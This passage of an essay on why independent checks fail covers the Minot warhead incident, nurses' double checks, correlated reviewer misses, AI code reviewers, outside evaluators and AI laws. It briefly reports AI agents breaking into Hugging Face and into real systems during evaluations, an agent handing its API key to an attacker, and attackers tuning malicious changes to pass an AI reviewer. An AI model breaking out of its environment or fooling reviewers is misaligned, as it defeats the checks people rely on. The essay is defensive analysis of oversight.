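The bomber sat at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. After the flight, it sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew collecting the missiles followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then, the warheads had been missing for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing.

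Four of these groups (the breakout crew, the convoy crew, the crew chief and the aircrew) had to verify the payload. If each group overlooked a live warhead one time in twenty, and their mistakes were unrelated, all four would overlook it about once in 160,000 such mix-ups. But their mistakes were related, because everyone believed the missiles were harmless. The work documents also listed the pylon the crews were moving, so checking the pylon against the documents would have reinforced that belief.

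The Air Force's full account of the incident is classified, and the public accounts give few reasons why each person acted as they did. The Defense Science Board concedes that people may have skipped the checks because they believed no nuclear weapons were involved. It adds that the same checklist applied whatever people thought the missiles contained. That makes sense, because the checks were meant to catch mistaken beliefs.

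One man, a deputy maintenance chief at Minot, did notice that the pylon's number wasn't the one he expected, but he didn't tell his supervisor or ask anyone to verify the payload. About 25 people failed in some duty, according to the general who led the investigation.

### Cones, placards and a sheet of paper

Over the years the crews had replaced the written procedure with a quicker one. Under the written procedure, the breakout crew's first check should take about 45 minutes, and no other work may begin until it ends. In practice the convoy crew hooked up the trailer during the check, as it did this time. A breakout crew that took the full 45 minutes would have kept colleagues waiting beside a trailer ready to leave.

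Minot stored live and harmless missiles in the same building, and staff had also cut back the markings that distinguished them. They had once surrounded the harmless missiles with orange cones and put placards on several sides of the pylon, but by 2007 they used only a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Defense Science Board couldn't find a written directive that specified the markings, so an inspector comparing the sheet with the rules might have found nothing wrong.

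The Air Force had also dropped a stronger control, which required crews to check serial numbers and sign a formal document at each handover. Crews who handled the warheads of long-range missiles still did this, but the practice had ended for bomber weapons because those normally left storage only for exercises on the base. The remaining instruction was to "verify which payload is installed", and some crews didn't take "verify" to mean that they had to look.

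Each shortcut saved time, and the earlier missiles had presumably been harmless. A crew that skipped the check would have been right every time, and so would have learned to see it as unnecessary. An engineer who approves requests for model weights learns the same lesson if every request for a year comes from an honest colleague.

The investigators reviewed inspection reports back to 1996 and found no deficiency that pointed to the incident, and Minot had usually done well. One reason is that the Air Force scheduled some inspections up to 18 months ahead, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Units could pick their best people and equipment for the day. A readiness inspection might also require a base to prepare as few as one aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Defense Science Board's study,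 told senators the scope was "too thin".

The inspectors therefore saw hand-picked crews following the written procedure and missed the ordinary crews' shortcuts. More inspections of the same kind would have repeated the error. According to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*, three and a half years later the panel found progress and some serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections of the bomber and missile units.

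### Two nurses and one syringe

Nobody had counted how often the crews at Minot skipped their checks before August 2007. Hospitals have better figures on a similar check, in which a second nurse verifies a drug before the first gives it to a patient.

Between April and September 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Observers recorded each dose as it happened. A reviewer who didn't know whether a second nurse had checked the dose then compared the observers' notes with the patient's chart.

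The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Its policy, which included a flow chart, said the check had to be independent, meaning that the two nurses were not to tell each other anything about the drug before or during the check.

| What the observers saw | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| A primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| An incomplete check, or none | 231 | 6.5% |

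Priming means the first checker tells the second what to expect. Suppose a child needs 0.5 millilitres of a drug and the nurse has drawn up 5. If she holds out the syringe and says "half a millilitre", her colleague hears the correct dose and looks for something that agrees with it. If she says nothing, her colleague has to read the syringe and the chart for herself. In Sydney, a second nurse took part in more than nine out of ten of the required checks, so the nurses weren't avoiding work, but they talked during a procedure that was meant to be silent.

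An auditor who counted signatures would probably have been satisfied. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses do or don't follow such rules, warns that a documented check isn't necessarily an independent one. Similarly, an approval log for model weights can show that two employees approved a request, but not that the first wrote "looks fine, just the usual evaluation copy" before the second opened it.

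The required double checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independent checking reduces errors. The hospital spent an estimated 2.7 million Australian dollars a year on the second nurse's time.

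Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy left the choice to them, and they made fewer errors on those, 29 per 100 against 37. People may check more carefully when they have a reason to want the check. But nurses who chose a second check were also less likely to be multitasking, which may explain some of the difference even after adjustment.

A randomised trial avoids that problem because chance decides who gets a second checker. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, put 43 pairs of intensive care and emergency nurses through a simulated case with planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found the errors, against two of the 22 told to check singly, so the second checker helped but most pairs still failed. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers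 From Using Them* adds that double checks worked best on a simple error, a wrong vial, and helped less with an error in a weight-based dose, which takes some thought to catch.

The 2019 review that PSQH was answering, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, covered thirteen studies and concluded that the evidence was insufficient. It reported that one of the three best studies found a benefit, one found none, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule, whereas PSQH counted two of the three in favour of double checking.

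A trial published in March 2026 tested independent checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared drugs with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with a colleague who checked separately. Single checkers caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. Only nurses with at least five years' experience did better in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than they did alone, perhaps because they expected their colleague to catch what they missed.

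### The chance that both miss

Suppose each of two checkers misses a fault with probability *p*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p*². Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites a Canadian calculation of this kind, in which a second check cuts the error rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400.

If the misses tend to coincide, the formula needs a second term. Let *r* be the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for checkers who always miss the same faults:

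P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

This follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two misses is the rate of joint misses minus *p*², and dividing it by the variance of each miss, *p*(1 − *p*), gives *r*.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss, with *p* = 5% | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% |
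| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.3 makes a joint miss almost seven times as likely. More careful checking doesn't fully offset the correlation. If both checkers halve their miss rate to 2.5% and *r* stays at 0.3, they both miss 0.8% of faults, three times as many as two checkers with the original 5% miss rate whose misses are unrelated.

Checkers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other. Suppose nine in ten faults are ordinary, and each checker misses 1% of them. The rest look normal to anyone with the usual training, and each checker misses 41% of those. Each checker then misses 5% of all faults. Even if two checkers work in separate buildings, both miss 1.7% of faults, the same as in the table's row for 0.3. A third checker with the same training would reduce this only to about 0.7%, or 1 in 145, while the simple calculation gives 1 in 8,000.

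In the 2026 nursing trial, single checkers missed 33.7% of the errors, so pairs whose misses were independent should have missed about 11%. The pairs missed 22.3%, which gives an *r* of about 0.5 under the same formula. Part of that correlation may reflect reduced effort rather than shared blind spots, because the formula assumes that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone.

At Minot, *r* was probably close to 1 for this fault, because the crews worked from the same outdated documents, followed the same routine and held the same belief about the load. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. By that standard, a crew member who compared the pylon's number with the work document but never looked at a missile had not made a check, because the number and the document counted as one source.

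### Is a second AI model a second checker?

Computer scientists have raised the same doubt about software. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated. Some inputs are hard for everyone, like the tenth fault in the example above.

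Language models seem to have this problem too. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them and found that, when two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them. Answering test questions differs from reviewing code, so the figure doesn't give *r* for a reviewer, but it suggests that buying the second model from another supplier won't bring *r* down to zero.

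Anthropic has Claude help review routine changes to the code that protects its weights. By August 2026, according to The Next Web, Claude was also writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production systems, so a Claude reviewer will often read code written by another copy of Claude. If the first copy left a storage folder open because nothing in its training made that look wrong, the second is more likely to approve the change than a reviewer without that training.

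An AI reviewer has real advantages. It can read every line of every change, and it doesn't get bored on a Friday afternoon. It may well have a lower *p* than a human. But a worse checker with different weaknesses can be the better second one. Take an AI author who overlooks 5% of faults, and suppose that another copy also overlooks 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. The two miss 3.1% together. Now replace the copy with a human who overlooks 20%, with a correlation of 0.1. For unequal checkers the formula becomes

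P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

and gives 1.9%. The numbers are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

If the reviewer is a model that anyone can use, an attacker can privately test versions of his malicious change on it until one passes, which he can't do with a particular human colleague. A code comment that misleads one copy of the model will probably mislead every copy.

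Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contains a fuller example of AI review. The company gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes. It opened by noting the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some test material had leaked in. It also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising the official risk level. Anthropic published all this and called the criticisms fair.

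So the review was a real check, but it would probably miss whatever Anthropic's own records leave out, since the model read the same records as the staff. For example, staff could not have mentioned the eleven-month gap on the human feedback platforms in internal messages before somebody noticed it. That failure is also a clear case of *r* = 1. Anthropic had described its later monitoring of conversations as a backstop to the filters, but the setting that switched off the filters also kept flagged conversations from reaching any review.

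Anthropic later had a Claude model search those conversations, and staff read some of the ones it flagged. That check can reveal false alarms but not conversations the model missed, and reading a random sample of the 133 million exchanges would be an impractical way to find something rare. However, 378 of the flagged transcripts came from contractors' deliberate attempts to get dangerous answers. If Anthropic knows how many such attempts there were in total, it can work out what share of them the search caught. The Next Web doesn't report that share.

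### Separate people, separate routes

Most ways of lowering *r* are organisational. When two people have to find every access point to a model's weights, many companies would have the first write a list and the second review it. This primes the second person with what is on the list and gives him no reason to think of access points it omits. It's better for each to write a list before seeing the other's. The approval tool for weights can likewise hide the first approver's decision and comments until the second has decided.

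The two checkers should come from different teams. In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff had to spot planted errors and hazards around a dose of an opioid drug. Physicians were more likely to notice the patient's documented allergies, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates. A physician paired with a nurse or healthcare assistant would presumably miss less than two physicians. For model weights, one checker could come from the storage team and the other from the network team.

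The two checkers should also start in different places, one from the decryption keys and the other from the machines that hold files, and swap routes the next quarter. Someone who has followed the same route four times tends to notice the same things as before. But a person new to the key system will be slower and will miss things his predecessor knew by heart.

A company can also use two separate lists to estimate how many access points both checkers missed. Suppose the first checker finds 40 access points and the second finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second found 24 of the first's 40, or 60%. If the second also found 60% of all access points, the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the checkers share habits. For example, if both find the obvious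 routes and neither looks at old research servers, their lists will overlap heavily even though many access points are missing from both. A company should therefore treat four as a minimum.

Separate checkers still need to know what to look at. In a simulation of nurses giving chemotherapy, adding a specific instruction to check the patient's identification raised detection of identification errors by 65 percentage points. Patient Safety Solutions reports that a general reminder to "think critically" had virtually no effect. Minot's "verify which payload is installed" would have been better as an instruction to look at each missile and write down its serial number. For weights, "review the permissions" could become "open each group and write down every person in it". A shared checklist lowers *p* for the faults it lists but pushes *r* towards 1 for those it leaves out, so each checker should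 also spend some time checking without it.

All this is too slow to do for every request. Independent checks took the nurses in the 2026 trial about five minutes longer for each set of drugs. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that double-checking only the high-risk drugs during preparation caught more errors than double-checking everything. This is weak evidence because the hospital units it compared differed in other ways, but it fits the Sydney result, where a rule requiring double-checks for most drugs had become a ritual. An AI developer might reserve fully separate checks for new copies of the weights, changes to the list of approvers and key exports.

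### Planted faults

A company can't count the faults that all its checkers missed, but it can plant some and count how many they find. For access to weights, useful plants include:

- an extra account hidden in a group inside another group,
- a decoy copy of the weights in an old backup folder,
- a service account that can decrypt the decoy and has no listed owner,
- an approval request whose reason doesn't match the file it names.

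The results should be broken down by type, because an overall score can hide serious failures. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants found or avoided a median of six out of eight planted items, and 95% drew up the right volume. But only 55% noticed the wrong drug, so almost half would have given it. Participants also carried out a median of just one of the seven steps of the double check.

A test with few plants gives only a rough estimate of a team's miss rate. A team that finds all 20 plants could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. To bring that upper limit below 5%, it would have to find 60 out of 60. Several teams can pool their results over a year to reach that many plants.

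Giving two checkers the same planted flaws also measures *r*. If each misses 20 out of 100 and they miss 10 of the same ones, the joint miss rate is 10%, compared with 4% if their misses were unrelated. The formula gives *r* = (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.4. A company could run this test with a human reviewer and an AI reviewer before deciding how much the second adds. Testing the AI reviewer takes little effort because it can work through thousands of altered code changes overnight. The same method would have strengthened the review of Anthropic's Risk Report. Someone could have removed three known incidents from a copy of the draft and counted how many of the omissions the model missed.

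Planted faults have their own risks. A decoy account that someone forgets to remove becomes a real weakness, so each plant needs an expiry date and an entry on a list that the checkers can't see. Staff may learn to recognise the plants by their style. Plants are also limited to faults their maker can think of, and a maker who trained with the checkers will tend to choose faults they already know, so people from outside the team should make some of them.

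The Minot incident points to a risk in using decoys. The base stored real weapons and harmless lookalikes in the same building, and people who believe they are handling the harmless kind stop checking. An engineer who has come across five decoy weight files may assume that the sixth is also a decoy. The company should store decoys away from real weights where the test allows it, and keep a hash of each decoy so that software can distinguish decoys from real weights.

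### What only insiders know

Engineers often object that someone from another team will miss what only insiders know. The evidence partly supports this. Only one person at Minot, a deputy maintenance chief, noticed the wrong pylon, and he did so because he knew which number to expect. The bomber belonged to Barksdale, so its crew presumably came from there, and they missed the warheads too. In the 2026 trial, independent checking helped the experienced nurses but not the newer ones. Someone unfamiliar with a company's systems might never learn that the "scratch" folder on one cluster holds last month's checkpoints.

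But the deputy's knowledge didn't help because he didn't act on it. Patient Safety Solutions lists deference to authority and the feeling that somebody else is responsible among the reasons double checks fail. An outsider who doesn't work for the supervisor has less to lose by asking an awkward question. Barksdale's convoy crew had no special knowledge of Minot, but they found the warheads by doing what the checklist required.

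A company can use both kinds of checker if the outsider works alone first. If the engineer who built the storage system starts by giving her a tour, he primes her with his own idea of where the weights are. She should first make her own list of where they are, working from the network, the keys and the machines, and give a copy to someone outside the engineer's team. Then she should ask him what she has missed, and he will probably mention the scratch folder. She should also ask him about everything on her list that he didn't expect.

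## Outside examiners and the laws that call for them

An outside examiner who lists a model's access points before anyone shows her the system may catch some that the engineers miss, but only if the company allows the examination. Companies admit several kinds of examiner, and what each can establish about access to the weights depends on what she is allowed to see and how much of it she can publish.

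Outside examiners could check a recent claim by Anthropic. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April. The company says the drive reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the systems where it keeps weights or customer data, but it gives no figures. The announcement also shows that some accounts still had standing access in spring 2026, a year after the company described a system in which employees request access to weights each time. Most of these may have been service accounts or accounts that reached only customer data, which an examiner would want to check.

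### Auditors, testers and embedded evaluators

A certification auditor checks controls that the company has defined. SOC 2 is an American scheme in which an accounting firm reports on a company's description of its own controls. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Both let the company decide what the audit covers, so the audit might include the product that customers use but leave out the training cluster.

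The auditor tests a sample of what is inside the boundary. If the control were a quarterly review of standing access, she might pick 25 accounts from the company's list and look for a signed review of each. She could find all 25 reviews and still not learn that the list was missing a forgotten service account.

A penetration tester tries to get past the access controls. If she succeeds, she has shown that the route wasn't locked, but if she fails, she has shown only that one person with a given starting point couldn't get in during the time allowed. The starting point matters a lot for weights. A tester who starts on the internet with no account imitates the outsiders whom Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop, while one who starts with a researcher's laptop and security key imitates the insider whom ASL-3 leaves out. A company could easily commission the first kind of test and describe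 it as a test of its weight security.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and the risks they pose, lists two related tests in its *Updates*. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, also after three weeks. Neither summary mentions weights, but since both tests found vulnerabilities in such a short time, another week of testing would probably have found more.

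An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access to its internal systems. She could check the permission system to see which accounts had standing access on 1 April and which have it today, then ask the owner of each remaining account why the account still needs it. After a year, though, she may have picked up the staff's assumptions about where the weights are, and will tend to overlook the same places they do.

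| Examiner | What she could establish about Anthropic's claim | What she could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certification auditor | That staff reviewed the listed accounts on schedule | Accounts and copies outside the list or the audit's boundary |
| Penetration tester | That a particular account can or can't still open a decoy | Routes she had no time or permission to try |
| Embedded evaluator | How many accounts had access before and after, and why the rest keep it | Systems that neither she nor her hosts think of |

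These jobs complement each other more than they compete. A tester could start with the evaluator's list of remaining accounts, and the test results would show whether the list was right.

### Six desks at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had embedded six METR employees. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

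The arrangement is the top level of a scheme with three tiers.

| Tier | Evaluator | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions |
| Third | METR | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier |

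SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the redaction categories as customer data, privileged information and architecture, while Reuters reports that all three are off limits to METR. Both accounts may be true,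 since employees working beside METR could accidentally reveal such details.

The right to comment on redactions would have been useful in August, when Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten weight controls. An evaluator who had read the full text could have written, for example, that five of the caveats were trivial and one was serious. This would have told a thief nothing useful, except perhaps that there was a weakness worth looking for.

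Neither Reuters nor Infobae reports whether METR's job includes weight security, though "practices" is broad enough to cover it. By 5 November, METR had released reviews of two parts of the August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research, but none of the part on weight controls. In the published record, nobody has said that any of the six outsiders with desks at Anthropic is checking who can read the weights.

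If METR did take this on, two of the exclusions, architecture details and customer data, would get in the way. An examiner has to know how large the model is to judge an egress limit, but the file's size reveals roughly how many weights the model has, which a developer may well regard as a detail of architecture. Anthropic could instead tell her only how many days a compressed copy would take to send out, but she would then be relying on the company's calculation. Inference servers also hold the weights in memory while they process customers' questions, so a rule against seeing those questions may also prevent her from examining the servers and some of their logs.

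Outside examiners might also lack the right expertise. Infobae lists four conditions that Anthropic sets for outside evaluators: skill, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Its example of skill is noticing that an evaluation has failed because the model is only pretending to be aligned. Someone can be very good at that without knowing how to trace permissions through nested groups. To check access controls on weights, Anthropic would probably need a different team, or METR would need different people.

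Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. The working conditions are similar, but a bank can't choose its regulator or end the examination, whereas METR has access through an agreement with the company it examines.

### OpenAI's promise

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators in September 2026 and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI promised a similar arrangement.

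Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description didn't accurately characterise all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it didn't seek approval rights over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

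In October, one person from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring, which is evidence that outsiders do get access. But they visited for three weeks rather than staying permanently, and METR's summary doesn't present the test as a result of the pledge.

OpenAI's handling of an earlier report shows how a company can change a report through editing, even without a veto. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outside researchers helped to investigate. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the resulting report and removed non-public data, while the researchers maintained that the main conclusions hadn't changed. Even if they're right, emphasis can affect how serious an access problem appears. For example, "Seventy-one people outside the approved list could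 read the weights" and "some permissions were broader than necessary" could both accurately describe the same company.

### Who chooses the examiner

Reuters reports that experts worry about reviewers' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Money is also part of the concern. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which they charge for model use. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it doesn't need fees from AI companies.

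An outside examiner needs access, which only the developers can give. They might invite somebody else next time if an evaluator is known for harsh reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The company may have had good reasons, and this was a test of the model, not of its security, but the company was free to decline.

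Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but a listed company that dismisses its auditor has to hire another because the law requires an audit. A developer that parts with a voluntary evaluator doesn't have to replace it. A legal duty to have an examiner would therefore help even if the developer still picked the firm, and having someone else pick would help more.

Developers have a serious argument for keeping some control, because an evaluator who knows how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. Reuters' sources say both companies fear this. The parties have discussed having company staff watch embedded teams at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

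Watching the evaluators would weaken a check on access, because an administrator who knows about an emergency account is less likely to mention it with a manager's representative in the room. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about limits on access. The rule against working for two developers at once seems more reasonable, but it would leave fewer evaluators who have seen how one company guards its backups and so are quicker to notice that another doesn't.

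More than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for examiners against retaliation, RBC-Ukraine reports. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). As an evaluator, METR has an interest in what the standard requires, but published rules at least let others see where a particular arrangement falls short.

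METR's early work was much less formal than this. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the organisation describing that work, with Anthropic and OpenAI, as a trial of informal procedures, with no formal arrangements or commitments on access yet.

### The examiner's own locks

An examiner who can see sensitive systems gives attackers another person to impersonate, bribe or hack. METR has been unusually open about this risk. Its *How we protect confidential information*, published in February 2026, describes precautions much like Anthropic's, including strong login keys, approved devices, and a list of the only applications that may run on its computers. In March 2026, someone stole one of METR's API keys.

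A researcher with no access to sensitive material had set up agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, behind a web application with a Google login. Much of the code was written by AI, and it contained a flaw that silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key. Over three weeks, he used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

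According to METR (2026), nobody noticed sooner because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the data on refused requests, and it wasn't being billed. The key gave access only to public models. METR revoked it, and its security consultants found no wider breach.

The second incident came closer to sensitive material. In May, hackers were probing METR's public systems, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database that was supposed to contain only results from public models but also included some data from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had touched the same entry point in passing, but METR believes they didn't find the flaw.

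According to a footnote, METR had shut down nearly all its public services, including this one, after a tip about the hackers. It brought this service back a few days later without examining it closely enough to notice the bug.

METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of controls at one date. It gives no assurance about a server that a researcher later rents on his own account. METR's published near miss is not good evidence that it is careless, since most organisations don't publish theirs, and it has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. It is sensible for an AI developer to include each examiner in its inventory of access points and ask the same questions about devices, keys and emergency accounts.

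An examiner's environment can also fail to contain the model being tested. Anthropic reported in July that its models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations because a third party had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic admits that its own precautions had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run them in a sealed environment, keep the API keys outside it and verify the settings before each evaluation.

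The safest way to check access to weights is probably to embed METR's staff at the company and have them work on its laptops. To find out who can read the weights, they need the permission tables, the history of changes and the key log, but not the weights themselves. Those records should also stay on the company's machines, because a complete list of routes to the weights would be very useful to a thief.

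### What the laws ask for

The laws on frontier AI rely mostly on documents that the companies write about themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Europe and California. A framework, such as Anthropic's RSP, is a company's published policy on catastrophic risks. It should include measures against theft of the model.

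The EU AI Act places legal obligations on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, who can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

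SB 53 therefore makes a promise enforceable without setting how much to promise. That has an odd effect on a company's lawyers. Consider two sentences that a framework might contain:

- "We restrict access to model weights as appropriate."
- "Nobody can decrypt model weights without a second person's approval."

A vague claim is safer to publish than a specific one because hardly anything could refute it, while a single unexplained line in a key log would refute the specific claim. Stelling and colleagues found many vague claims when they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to companies not knowing what to write. Seven of the twelve scored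 zero on involving internal auditors.

The scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ, and a company with vague documents may have excellent access controls.

They also say that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. If a court had to decide whether a company had broken a commitment like the one Habryka and Karnofsky argued over, much of the case would depend on the meaning of "insider". Even if the company clearly lost, a $1 million penalty would be only about 1.3% of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

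The EU Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). They propose a classification of the kinds of access an evaluator might get, and report that evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. They focus on testing what models can do. An examiner of weight security would need a different kind of access, to permissions and logs.

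Other American states have followed California. METR's guide for staff at AI companies covers New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, along with the California and EU rules. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal summary on the site Mondaq.

At the federal level, there is no statute, only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. RBC-Ukraine adds that it contains no clear instructions on how to do the reviews, so a company could presumably satisfy it with an audit that doesn't cover the weights.

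| Instrument | What the company must provide | Would it prove who can read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | A framework for the AI Office, and "appropriate" access for evaluators | Not by itself, since the framework is a description and the access has no set meaning |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, which the company must then follow | No, though evidence of a broken promise could lead to a fine |
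| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor, voluntarily | Only if the company and its auditor choose to check |

A legal duty to prove that access controls work would require records that a company can't write from memory. For example, a regulator might pick a date and give the company two days to list every account that could decrypt a particular model on that date and provide the key log for that week. Only a company that keeps good records, rather than just having a policy, could do this, so a failure to answer would be useful evidence for the regulator.

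Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require frontier developers to engage external evaluators, disclose risks and incidents, and answer to the government.

### Inspectors with the law behind them

Other dangerous industries have had compulsory security checks for years. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American compliance regimes. Besides leadership, each regime needed security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Regimes in which one of these was weak had more frequent security gaps.

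By that measure, AI has a reasonable set of requirements in the SL3 and SL5 control lists, and the beginnings of enforcement in California's fines. Verification is the least developed part, and Mitch and colleagues outline four ways to organise it.

| Approach | How it would verify security | RAND's rating of the security achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Audits, inspections in person, government penetration tests, protected whistleblowers | High |
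| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Periodic audit by a third party, regular vulnerability scans | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Periodic audit by a third party, regular vulnerability scans | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal regime | Low |

The ratings are RAND's judgement, since nobody has run any of these regimes for AI. They depend mostly on whether developers can opt out. A developer that finds federal authorisation too demanding can decline federal business, and an industry body that sets strict standards may lose its members. Only the government-enforced regime would cover every high-risk developer, and it is also the one RAND considers capable of requiring defences against state attackers.

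It would also cost the most. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow innovation and shut out small firms. They also see an advantage in the industry's version, because companies may follow rules they helped to write more sincerely than rules imposed on them. That deserves some weight, given that staff at Minot did not follow the written procedure.

Government penetration testers are the most interesting item in the table because the company wouldn't choose them and they might know techniques that private testers don't. The Air Force's scheduled visits to Minot missed the crews' everyday shortcuts, so a statute meant to reveal the ordinary state of a company's permissions would have to allow unannounced inspections.

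Some outside checks could start before any law requires them. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government give developers wider access to its penetration testing and personnel vetting. The SL5 draft leaves open whether a private company can vet the custodians of its weights well enough by itself, and access to government vetting would help with that question.

### Proving it to a rival

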